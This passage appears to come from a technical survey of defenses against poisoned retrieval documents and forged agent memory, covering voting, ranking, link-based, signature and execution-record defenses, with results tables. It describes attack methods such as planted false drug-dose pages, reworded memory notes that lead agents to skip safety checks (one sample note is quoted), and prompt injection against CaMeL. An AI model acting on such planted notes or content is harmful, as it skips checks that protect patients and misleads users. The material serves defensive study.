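Other results go the opposite way, with the smaller model resisting better. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Qwen 2.5-7B had an average robustness score of 49.3% in persuasive conversations, compared with 32.5% for the 72B version. The study concludes that training methods matter more than size. In *The Facade of Truth*, GPT-5's final belief score for the most subtly false claims was 3.91, higher than Llama3-8B's 3.39. Most of these experiments used short statements or conversations, and none let an attacker keep revising a planted page against the strongest models of late 2026.

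GLM-5.1's results show why "stronger" is hard to define here. Without a description of the new attacks, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 30% in the first round, not much better than Qwen3-Max's 20%. With a description, GLM-5.1 recovered to 82% and Qwen3-Max only to 22%. The two models answered these questions about equally well without documents (70% and 74%), so a difference in remembered facts can't easily explain the gap. GLM-5.1 seems to have been much better at using the description.

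Memory may still have helped GLM-5.1. It could answer only 30% of the MuSiQue questions from memory. Describing the attacks in the first round raised its accuracy on that dataset from 16% to 49%, well short of the 82% it reached with no attack. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this again suggests that a model resists attacks best when it already knows the answer.

Chen, He and colleagues give two examples of GPT-5 with its thinking mode on. In one, Reuters had reported that a plane crash injured five people on board, while a planted page reported no injuries on board and cited an invented press release from the aviation authority. GPT-5 identified the conflict but used its reasoning to explain away the true report. It chose the planted page because that page cited official sources, and it suggested that the other reports were early and unreliable. The two examples were hand-picked,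 so they can't show how often this happens.

Attackers don't need an especially strong model to produce convincing text. When the small model Qwen3-4B revised MIRAGE's documents, the attack succeeded 69% of the time after retrieval, compared with 78% for gpt-oss-120b. As models improve, attackers can use better ones to write forgeries and to search for weaknesses in the defense.

To test convincingly whether capability alone closes the gap, researchers would use claims that no model could know from training, such as a newly changed dose limit. They would give the models honest and false pages on the same questions and no other evidence. The attacker would have a current model, a description of the defense and many attempts. Researchers would record wrong answers and refusals with and without an attack. If each new generation of models came closer to its no-attack accuracy without refusing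 more questions, that would be strong evidence that better reading is enough, and that even determined attackers leave some trace in their texts that a capable model can find.

If newer models improved only on facts they already knew, the gain would come from memory rather than better reading. If a model did well by looking up the regulator's own announcement or finding out who had published each page, its users would be safer, but the protection would come from evidence the attacker didn't write.

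## Search rank, links and independent agreement

Some defenses that use search rank, links from other sites or agreement among documents derive part of the signal from text that the attacker wrote, even though these signals are external and so should be harder to fake than a calm tone.

### Asking each document separately

Agreement measures whether other documents give the same answer. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved documents at once, so one false document can include arguments against the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each document separately and then combining the answers. A poisoned document can change only the answer based on it.

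When a question has fixed answer options, the system takes a vote. Planted documents push the lowest-ranked honest ones out of the results. If the leading answer among the remaining honest documents beats the runner-up by more votes than there are planted documents, the attacker can't change the outcome, whatever the planted documents contain.

Suppose a health assistant retrieves ten honest documents about melvoridine. Seven give the correct maximum dose of 40 mg, one gives 60 mg by mistake, and two don't mention the dose. The four lowest-ranked documents all give 40 mg, so each planted document that displaces one of them removes a correct answer from the results.

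| Planted documents | Honest votes for 40 mg | Honest votes for 60 mg | Lead | Guarantee holds? | If all planted documents give 80 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes | 40 mg wins 6 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes | 40 mg wins 5 to 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No | 40 mg wins 4 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | No | 80 mg wins 4 to 3 |

An attacker who would accept any wrong answer could plant three documents supporting 60 mg and force a tie. If the attacker needed the answer to be 80 mg, three documents would still leave it one vote behind.

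Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords that enough answers share.

On multiple-choice news questions, Llama-2-7B got 78% right without an attack and was guaranteed to get at least 69% right with up to one planted document among ten, whatever it contained. For short written answers, the guaranteed share was only 34%. Real attacks did less harm than that figure allows. Against a PoisonedRAG document, the keyword version of the defense got 64% right, compared with 9% for the undefended system. The model is old, but the guarantee rests on a counting argument that applies to any model.

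### How many documents really vote

The vote depends on documents that contain the answer, and there may be few of them. Shen, Imana and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in only 26% of the documents retrieved for an average question from RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, and in 31% for Natural Questions. Some of the other documents may have given the answer in different words, but ten retrieved documents can easily yield only three correct votes.

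A single planted document may then be enough. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG against CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one document per question. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 32% with GPT-5.4 mini. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, so a likely explanation is that no honest document contained the full answer. The model would answer "I don't know" when given most of these documents, and the planted document would supply the only clear vote. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that can be answered from one document, and they suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones first. The counting method also matters, because the same attack succeeded only 22% and 15% of the time against Divide-and-Vote, another voting defense.

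CamoDocs, Jung and colleagues' own attack, plants ten documents per question. Each mixes accurate material with the false answer, and the wording varies so that the ten don't look alike. RobustRAG's guarantee requires poisoned documents to make up less than half of the retrieved set, but here they made up more than half. The attack succeeded against RobustRAG on 53% to 64% of HotpotQA questions across five models, including GPT-5.4 mini (61%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (56%). On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with three open models, it succeeded 20% to 37% of the time. The planted documents made up less than 0.04% of each collection, so even a very small share of a collection can be most of what is retrieved for one question.

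TrustRAG, which discards groups of suspiciously similar documents, did better against CamoDocs, limiting the attack's success rate to 29% or less on HotpotQA. But honest reports of the same event also resemble one another. On NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional news that no model can answer from memory, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents when there was no attack, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Neither RobustRAG, which favors documents that agree, nor TrustRAG's filter, which rejects documents that are very similar, can determine from the text why the documents agree.

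### Adding more honest documents

A defender can also add correct texts to the collection, which makes it harder for the attacker to dominate the results. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on five question sets, then ran them again after adding a medium or large number of correct texts to each collection. The table gives attack success rates for PoisonedRAG and for the version of CorruptRAG that best withstood the added texts.

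| Question set | Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG-AK | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS MARCO | CorruptRAG-AK | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Much of the drop came from correct texts taking the planted texts' places in the results. Correct texts also helped by outnumbering the planted ones. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved more texts from an expanded collection, the results included more planted texts, but the attacks didn't succeed more often. On the original Natural Questions, retrieving more texts didn't stop most attacks, presumably because there were few additional correct texts to find.

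A hospital that maintains its own collection can add several good documents on each drug, but a search agent on the open web can only use what others have published. For a rarely used drug, that may be little more than the label.

### Using rank to choose between documents

A web search engine ranks pages partly by links and other evidence from outside the page, so its ranking is an external signal. The similarity ranking from a RAG system's own retriever usually isn't one, because it depends only on the text.

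Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, combine rank with agreement in five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each retrieved document alone, and the system drops documents that produce "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies how two statements are logically related, compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the system marks the pair as contradictory.
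3. The system represents each document as a point and draws a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it compares their highest-ranked documents first, then their next highest, and so on.
5. The model answers the question again, using only the documents in the chosen set.

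Suppose the system chooses the answer given by the most documents and uses search rank only to break ties. If the first and third results for melvoridine give 40 mg, and the second and fourth give 80 mg, it chooses 40 mg because the first result gives that figure. If the attacker plants a fifth page that also gives 80 mg, the false figure wins three to two, although none of the pages giving it ranks first.

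Checking every possible set is practical for up to about 20 documents, because 20 documents have roughly a million subsets. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs of documents, have the model answer from each pair, and apply the same selection to the 20 answers. Each document is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. With 50 documents, the top one has about a 99% chance of being in at least one pair and the last one has about a 2% chance, so rank has much more influence here.

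### What the guarantee assumes

ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest documents if the contradiction checks are perfect, the honest documents all agree, and fewer than half of the documents are poisoned. The honest documents then form a set without contradictions that contains more than half of the documents. Any other set without contradictions that includes a poisoned document can't include any honest ones, so it is smaller.

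Real checks make mistakes, and a second theorem allows for them if no more than a fifth of the documents are poisoned. If the checks are accurate enough, the chance of selecting a poisoned document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 20 documents, 4 of them poisoned, one version of the conditions requires the NLI model to report a false contradiction between honest answers less than 1.6% of the time and to miss a real contradiction less than about 25% of the time. The first limit becomes stricter as honest documents are added. Shen and colleagues' NLI model was correct about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, though those tests don't measure these two error rates directly.

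Their simulations are more reassuring. With 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, the method almost never selected a poisoned document until about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20, were poisoned.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that errors are independent, which an attacker has good reason to prevent. If the NLI model misreads the wording of a planted document, it will probably miss the contradiction with every honest document. Shen and colleagues tried one such wording, which led the answering model to say "A or B", where A is right and B is wrong. When the planted document ranked first of 50, the share of questions on which the system selected it rose from 61% to 72%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A in its final answer. Nobody revised the planted text after seeing the results, so this is a mild test of an adaptive attacker.

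### Whose ranking was it?

The next table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy with ten documents, one of which may contain false statements.

| Defense | RealtimeQA: no attack | False document first | False document tenth | Natural Questions: no attack | False document first | False document tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45% | 55% | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| AstuteRAG | 60% | 39% | 54% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 56.8% |
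| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy without an attack and was generally the most accurate under attack, though AstuteRAG beat it on TriviaQA when the false document came first (66% versus 60%).

However, Shen and colleagues replaced the search engine's order in these tests. Many of the snippets they collected from Google were cut off before the useful part, so they had another model, mxbai-rerank-large-v2, reorder them by relevance. The rank therefore depended on the text, which an attacker can write to suit the model. The researchers also put the false document at each position themselves, so their results show how much damage it does there but not how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there.

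Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top of search results is hard because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can manipulate rank and timestamps, and their guarantee holds wherever the planted documents appear in the results. Which view is right probably depends on the search query. A false page about a common drug has to outrank pages from regulators and hospitals, whereas Thomas Germain's page about hot-dog-eating reporters had no real competition.

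Relying on rank also makes a successful manipulation of the ranking more harmful. In a test with instructions planted in one of 50 documents, the attack succeeded against ReliabilityRAG about 22% of the time when that document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. When the document ranked first, the attack succeeded more often against ReliabilityRAG than against RobustRAG or AstuteRAG. Shah and Ozgur put their false article in first place.

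### Counting links

A link or citation usually records someone else's decision to point to a page. PageRank, an algorithm that Google used to rank web pages, turns those decisions into a score. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *RAGRank*, apply it to a RAG system's documents. The score of document *i* is

α(*i*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵢ / Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ) α(*j*)

*n* is the number of documents, β is 0.85, *j* runs over the documents that cite *i*, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of *j*'s citation of *i*. Each document starts with the same small score and passes 85% of its score to the documents it cites, divided according to the strength of the citations.

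Suppose four documents about melvoridine have equally strong citations. A hospital guideline cites the official label, and a textbook cites both the guideline and the label. The attacker's clinical summary cites only the invented Hartmann trial, and nobody cites the summary. Each document starts with a score of 0.15/4 = 0.0375, and the textbook and the summary get nothing more. The guideline also gets 85% of half the textbook's score, for a total of 0.053. The label gets 85% of the guideline's score and 85% of the other half of the textbook's, for a total of 0.099.

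| Document | Original graph | Attacker buys a link from the guideline | Attacker adds five pages that cite the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official label | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| Hospital guideline | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| Textbook | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Attacker's summary | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.088 |

Adding references to the summary would not raise its score, which is an advantage over judging the text. But one bought link raises the summary above the guideline, and five new pages raise it to twice the label's score. The pages cost almost nothing, so a system can't let every page's links count equally. Shen and colleagues describe an older search method that spreads trust outward from a small set of pages that people have checked. Under that method, the five new pages would have no trust to pass on, because no checked page leads to them, but the bought link would still raise the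 summary's score.

RAGRank adjusts a document's PageRank score for age and author. Once a document passes a set age, it loses one percentage point of its original score each month. If that age is 12 months, a three-year-old document keeps 76%. RAGRank then adds the average score of the author's documents. When a document has several authors, Jia and colleagues describe averaging their scores, but the formula adds them, which would reward a longer author list. An attacker can also list a respected author unless the system checks who wrote the document. The retriever first uses similarity to select twice as many documents as it needs, and the final score determines which half the model reads.

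### Citations that nobody made

Many collections contain no explicit citations, so Jia and colleagues inferred them in their experiments. A language model, Gemma 2-27B, compared pairs of similar documents and rated from 0 to 1 how far one continued the discussion in the other. If the rating showed a connection, they treated the later document as citing the earlier one.

An attacker can write a mostly accurate page about melvoridine, and the system may count later honest pages on the subject as citing it, even though nobody has endorsed it. If the system takes dates from the pages, the attacker can also give the page an early date. Jia and colleagues found false connections between honest and malicious documents, largely because the malicious ones also contained correct facts.

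The method still improved accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases on MS MARCO questions with one to five planted documents each. That dataset has no dates or authors, so the test didn't cover the method's adjustments for them. Jia and colleagues also tried five questions about hacking groups, planting ten false passages for each. The system answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages.

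### Learning which sites are credible

Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) used real links between websites in *CrediBench*. They built monthly graphs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, each with 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links. They trained models to predict experts' ratings of 11,520 news sites on a scale from 0 to 1, and to separate reliable from unreliable sites in a larger set. The table gives the best result for each kind of input in December 2024.

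| Input | Average error on news ratings | Accuracy on reliable or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every site | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Links only | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text only | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Links and text over several months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

Links carry useful information that the text doesn't, especially in the second task. But most of the sites in that task came from lists used to study phishing, in which attackers use fake sites to steal passwords or other data. A model trained only on the misinformation labels got 47% right on the mixed test, worse than guessing. The 85% therefore mainly reflects how well the model recognises phishing, and recognising a false drug dose may require quite different evidence. The sites' owners also had no reason to adapt to CrediBench, but attackers would if search agents started using it.

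Asking a language model about a site's reputation worked poorly. Given only the domain name, GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.162 on the news sites, barely better than predicting the same value for every site. Web search lowered the error only to 0.158.

A site's score also applies to every page on the site, whoever wrote it. The bixonimania papers appeared on a preprint server, which any scorer of whole domains would probably rate well because it hosts genuine research. An attacker can get the same benefit by breaking into a respected site, buying one that its owner has abandoned, or posting on one that accepts outside contributions. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia was the most authoritative correct source for three of the five questions, with scores of 0.85 to 0.92. An attacker who changed one fact in a long Wikipedia article would leave most of the article's connections to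 other documents in place.

### Ten pages from one source

Agreement is strong evidence only if the documents obtained their information separately. Suppose a report is three times as likely to give 40 mg when that figure is correct as when it isn't. Five independent reports then raise even odds to 243:1 (3⁵). If four of them copied the first, the odds are still only 3:1, and a system that counts all five as independent will be far too confident.

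Some tests of voting defenses don't account for this problem. To study attacks with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced irrelevant documents with GPT-4o's rewordings of relevant ones, so the honest documents could include several rewordings of the same page. When the four lowest-ranked of ten documents were planted, ReliabilityRAG with Mistral-7B answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, and RobustRAG with the same model answered about 26%. Adding reworded documents is a fair way to test the vote counting, but an attacker can reword a false page just as easily.

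An attacker can get around a limit of one vote per website by setting up more websites, and around a limit of one vote per owner by hiding who owns them. Both limits make the attack harder, though probably not by much for someone with a valuable target. Tracing where each page got its information would work best, but many pages don't list their sources.

Honest writers can also spread a false claim without the attacker's help. If a news site publishes the 80 mg dose and nine others repeat it in good faith, the attacker has planted only one document, but all ten votes are wrong. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't help, because it applies only when the honest majority would have produced the right answer. Copying isn't a problem when the shared source is the right one, as when ten pages quote melvoridine's official label.

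### True reports that nobody has confirmed

Suppose the regulator lowers the maximum dose of melvoridine from 40 mg to 20 mg. One page reports the change, and nine older pages still give 40 mg. Under RobustRAG, the older pages outvote the new one. ReliabilityRAG excludes it because it contradicts the others, and RAGRank finds no documents that cite it. None of the three methods can distinguish the page from a single document planted by an attacker. RAGRank's age adjustment barely helps because it takes only one percentage point a month from older pages.

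Jia and colleagues tested a related case in which an attacker publishes a blog post saying that a web domain is harmless before using it to spread malware. Without RAGRank, the model repeated the claim. With RAGRank, which gave the post a very low score, the model replied that it didn't know whether the domain was dangerous. This is the right response to a false reassurance, but a true warning from an unknown researcher would probably have scored about as low.

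An author's reputation can count in a new report's favor before anyone confirms it. Jia and colleagues recognize that an attacker could publish accurate material for a long time and then use the resulting authority for one false report, but they leave defenses against this to future work. In Spence's terms, reputation is a better signal than hedged wording because an attacker has to do months of extra work to build it, while an honest author builds it through their usual work. It loses that advantage if the attacker can buy or steal an established account.

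A system doesn't always have to choose one side. Shen and colleagues suggest that when there are several large, highly ranked sets of consistent documents, it could present each view or ask the user a question. This would still leave out a lone report, but a health assistant could also show a new figure that contradicts the rest, along with its date. It would then need to check whether the regulator had really issued the figure, which it could do with a digital signature even before any other page repeated it.

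## Signatures, execution records and limits on what text may do

A digital signature shows which key signed a text and whether the text has changed since. In the melvoridine example, the regulator has two linked keys, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it publishes. To sign the new dose limit, its software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If an attacker changes "20 mg" to "80 mg", the hash changes and the check fails. Without the private key, the attacker can't make a new signature that passes.

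The attacker can still sign the false summary with a different key, and that signature will be valid. A system therefore needs a reliable record of who owns each key and a rule about which signers to trust on drug doses. Even then, a signature shows only who vouches for a text, so if the regulator's staff mistype the dose, the signature on the announcement is still valid.

### Checking documents on entry

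The provenance standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) provides cryptographically signed manifests for digital content. *RAGShield* (Patil, April 2026) adapts this idea to the document collections behind government RAG systems. Each signature covers the document's hash, its source and the time of signing, and the system rejects documents with a missing or invalid signature. It strips out invisible text before hashing and blocks any document in which more than 20% of the content was hidden.

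Each source also has a trust value *τ*, which is 1.0 for federal law, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unknown sources. The retriever ranks documents by

score = similarity × *τ*^*α*

where *α* sets how much trust matters. Patil used an *α* of 1. Suppose the official melvoridine label, an agency publication, has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and the attacker's summary, submitted as a public comment, has 0.95. The label scores 0.64 and the summary about 0.29. For medical and legal questions, RAGShield also drops every document with a trust value below 0.8. That would exclude the attacker's summary, but also the pharmacist's correct reply if it arrived as a comment.

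RAGShield then tracks taint, the level of distrust assigned to a piece of text. Each passage inherits its document's taint level, and a combination of passages takes the highest level among them. An answer based on the official label and one public comment is therefore as tainted as the comment.

None of this stops an insider who has a valid key. RAGShield therefore compares each new document with the existing ones. It flags a document that covers the same topic as an authoritative one without closely matching it, that resembles few others, or that is far from the average for its topic.

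Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 attack documents. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defense | Entry checks only | Comparison with other documents only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone hiding text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
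| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defense | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The entry checks stopped every outsider but no insiders. The comparison alone stopped everyone, so the test can't show that signatures added any protection. The comparison also depends on text that the attacker wrote. The insider who knew the defense had a fixed set of 20 documents, and Patil describes no attempt to revise them after a rejection.

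In another test, an insider changed a single number in each of 20 documents already in the collection. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, because the comparison runs only on new documents. Patil suggests storing each document's hash on entry and checking it again later, which would expose such a change. The comparison also assumes that the collection starts clean. When 5% of it was already poisoned, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, rising to 12.9% when 10% was poisoned.

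Patil reports no false positives, but the comparison doesn't run on documents already in the collection, so this result is little evidence of how often the system would flag honest new ones. A genuine announcement of a lower dose would cover the same topic as the old label without matching it, and the system flags that kind of mismatch. The experiments also simulated the signatures and the rival defenses, and no deployed language model answered the questions.

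Patil derives a bound for attackers who can't forge signatures. If a share *p* of the documents have valid signatures, the attack success rate is at most (1 − *p*) times the rate without the defense. The bound is correctly zero when every document needs a signature. But at *p* = 0.9 it implies at least a tenfold reduction, which seems too optimistic for a system that still accepts unsigned documents. CamoDocs needed less than 0.04% of a collection, and an attacker could put all of that in the unsigned part.

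Unsigned documents will be common for some time. The US Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register, but Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing infrastructure yet. Most web pages are unsigned too, so a search agent that rejected all unsigned pages could use very little of the web.

### False notes about work already done

Signatures also fail when an attacker takes over a program that has permission to sign. This can happen with an agent's memory, the notes that an agent saves during a task and reads again later. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes an attack called FARMA, in which a compromised plug-in adds notes falsely stating that a required safety check has already taken place. The notes contain no commands, but the agent reads them as its own and skips the check. Later notes cite earlier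 ones, which makes the false history appear well established.

In 50 trials with each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the attack always made a medical-records agent import data without validating it. It succeeded about half the time on two other tasks, in which GPT-4o-mini also saw search passages or product listings that could contradict the notes.

Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defense, SENTINEL, that relies mainly on the wording of a note. It looks for five signals: a mismatch between the note's stated source and its content, a claim of more past runs than the memory contains, stock phrases, an implausibly perfect record, and a typical opening. Each signal adds at most 0.2 to a score, and SENTINEL rejects notes that score above 0.5, which takes at least three signals. The filter cut the attack's success rate to 0% on two tasks and 6% on the third, and rejected none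 of 326 genuine notes. But Karamchandani and colleagues found that it gave little protection against an attacker who knew the signals and paraphrased the notes.

In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim rebuilt the five-signal filter and measured how badly it failed on three tasks. The agent had to validate a source before adding a medical record, verify a claim before answering a question, or get the user's confirmation before making a purchase. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the check with a clean memory and skipped it with a poisoned one.

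The filter stopped all 180 attacks with obvious forgeries on each model. Rahman and Kim then reworded the notes to avoid the signals the filter looks for. With GPT-4o-mini, the reworded notes succeeded in 294 of 300 attempts without the filter and 297 of 300 with it. With GPT-4o, they succeeded 295 times without the filter and 300 times with it, and with Llama-3.1-8B, 133 times in both cases. Rahman and Kim suggest that the small model may have resisted more often because it missed what the notes implied, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

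A language model also reworded the notes automatically. It received the list of signals and was told after each attempt whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had not treated it as true. Its first note worked against both GPT models, and its fourth worked against Llama. The full text of one successful note was "Source X01 has been processed previously."

A wording filter can't safely reject that sentence, because an agent that had processed the source might write the same thing. Whether the note is true depends on what happened earlier, which can't be determined from the wording. A stricter filter also rejects genuine notes. When Rahman and Kim had the agent record real checks in the style of an audit log, the filter rejected them, and the agent lost about a third of the skips it was entitled to make.

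### Checking the record instead of the note

Proof-of-Execution Memory ignores the notes when it decides whether the agent may skip a check. The code that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate record, and adds an entry only when a safety check runs. Each entry names the action *a*, the subject *x* and the step number *s*, and includes a code calculated as

*m*ᵢ = HMAC_*k*(*a*ᵢ ‖ *x*ᵢ ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ₋₁)

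HMAC is a standard function that computes a short tag from a message and a secret key *k*, which only the trusted code has. The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined. Each tag depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

Suppose a hospital's agent must compare every dose with the official label before it writes a prescription. An attacker adds a note saying that someone has already checked the melvoridine dose, and the agent decides to skip the comparison. Before allowing this, the system recalculates the codes in its execution record to confirm that nobody has altered the record, then searches for an entry showing this check for this drug. If it finds one, the agent may skip the comparison; otherwise, the system runs it. The attacker could create a genuine entry only by causing the comparison to run, in which case the dose has been compared with the label.

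This stopped all 300 reworded attacks on each of the three models. Rahman and Kim compared it with other defenses in separate trials. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Reworded attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Wording filter | 99% | 67% |
| Reject notes that look unusual | 85% | 100% |
| Accept only signed notes | 99% | 100% |
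| Always run the check | 0% | 0% |
| Compare with the execution record | 0% | 100% |

Signing the notes didn't help because the attacker had taken over a plug-in with permission to write them, so the false notes had valid signatures.

The zero for the execution record follows almost directly from the design, since the code overrides any skip that has no matching entry. The agent also kept all its legitimate skips, which is more informative. Checking a record of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for one call to the model.

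Rahman and Kim also attacked the record directly. They tried to add an entry without the key, reuse a genuine entry about a different subject, and persuade the agent that a source was exempt from checking. All three attacks failed. The first two succeeded against a simplified version that ignored the chain and the subject, so both are necessary.

The record protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it. An attacker who steals the key or takes control of the trusted code can defeat it. An old entry also permits skipping the check forever unless the developer sets an expiry date, which matters if the regulator has since changed the label. An entry doesn't include the check's result, so a check that found a problem would leave the same entry as one that didn't, unless the developer logs only checks that pass.

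An execution record can't settle what dose is safe either. It can show that an agent opened the official label, but someone still has to compare the label with the claim.

### Looking up citations and matching quotations

A citation is only a credibility cue, but it becomes evidence when the system looks it up. Suppose 60% of both honest and forged texts about drug doses cite a study. The presence of a citation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the text is honest. Now suppose the system can find the study and confirm that it supports the claim for 90% of the citations in honest texts and 1% of those in forged texts. A confirmed citation has a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.006, or 90. A citation that fails the check has a ratio of about 0.1, so it cuts the odds that the text is honest by a factor of about ten.

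The system has to find the cited work and read it. It would not find "Hartmann et al., 2023" because no such trial exists. But an attacker could instead cite a real melvoridine trial that recommends 40 mg, and only reading the trial would reveal that its dose differs from the one in the attacker's text. An attacker could also publish a fake study and cite it. The bixonimania preprints, for example, would have passed a search for their titles.

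Quotations are easier to check because a program can compare them with the source word for word. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this kind of check in experiments where a judge answered questions about a story without seeing it. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers. A tool marked each of their quotations as verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

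Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88% when given debates between GPT-4-Turbo models, compared with 48% and 60% without help. They then varied what the debaters could submit to a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. Free text gave the model defending the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead.

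The language-model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations as true despite their instructions. Deleting these quotations would be safer than only labeling them, because the judges would never receive them.

A genuine quotation can also mislead. Suppose a real trial report states that patients who took 80 mg of melvoridine a day developed liver damage. An attacker could accurately quote "patients who took 80 mg of melvoridine a day" and leave out the rest. Khan and colleagues saw similar selective quotation when a single model argued for an answer and the judge could question it. Models defending a wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that refuted it. Human judges were right 78% of the time in this setting and language-model judges 54%. Making the lone model more persuasive lowered the language-model judge's accuracy, while making both models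 more persuasive in a two-sided debate raised it. An opponent in a debate can supply the missing passage, but there is no opponent to do this when a model reads an attacker's page.

### Limiting what a text can cause

A system can also limit the harm that an untrusted text can do, without deciding whether to believe it. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, whose earlier proposal to separate two models CaMeL builds on, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

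1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address inherits the email's tag.
4. Before each action, a rule written in advance allows or refuses it based on the tags. Here the rule might require the user's approval, because the address came from an email.

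A command hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. But the command could still make the second model return the attacker's address, so CaMeL also needs the tags and rules.

A false page is just as convincing under CaMeL. If a user asks for the maximum dose of melvoridine, the second model may find a false figure of 80 mg on the attacker's page, and the assistant will report it. But a hospital could add a rule that its prescription tool accepts only doses from the official label. The assistant then couldn't prescribe the false dose, though it might still include it in an answer.

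Each CaMeL rule applies to one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. This check can enforce an order of steps, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from a network.

### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL blocks many attacks but also prevents many legitimate tasks from being completed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested it on simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The paper's adaptive attacker rewrote injected instructions up to six times, using only feedback on whether each version had worked.

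| Model | Tasks completed without a defense | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

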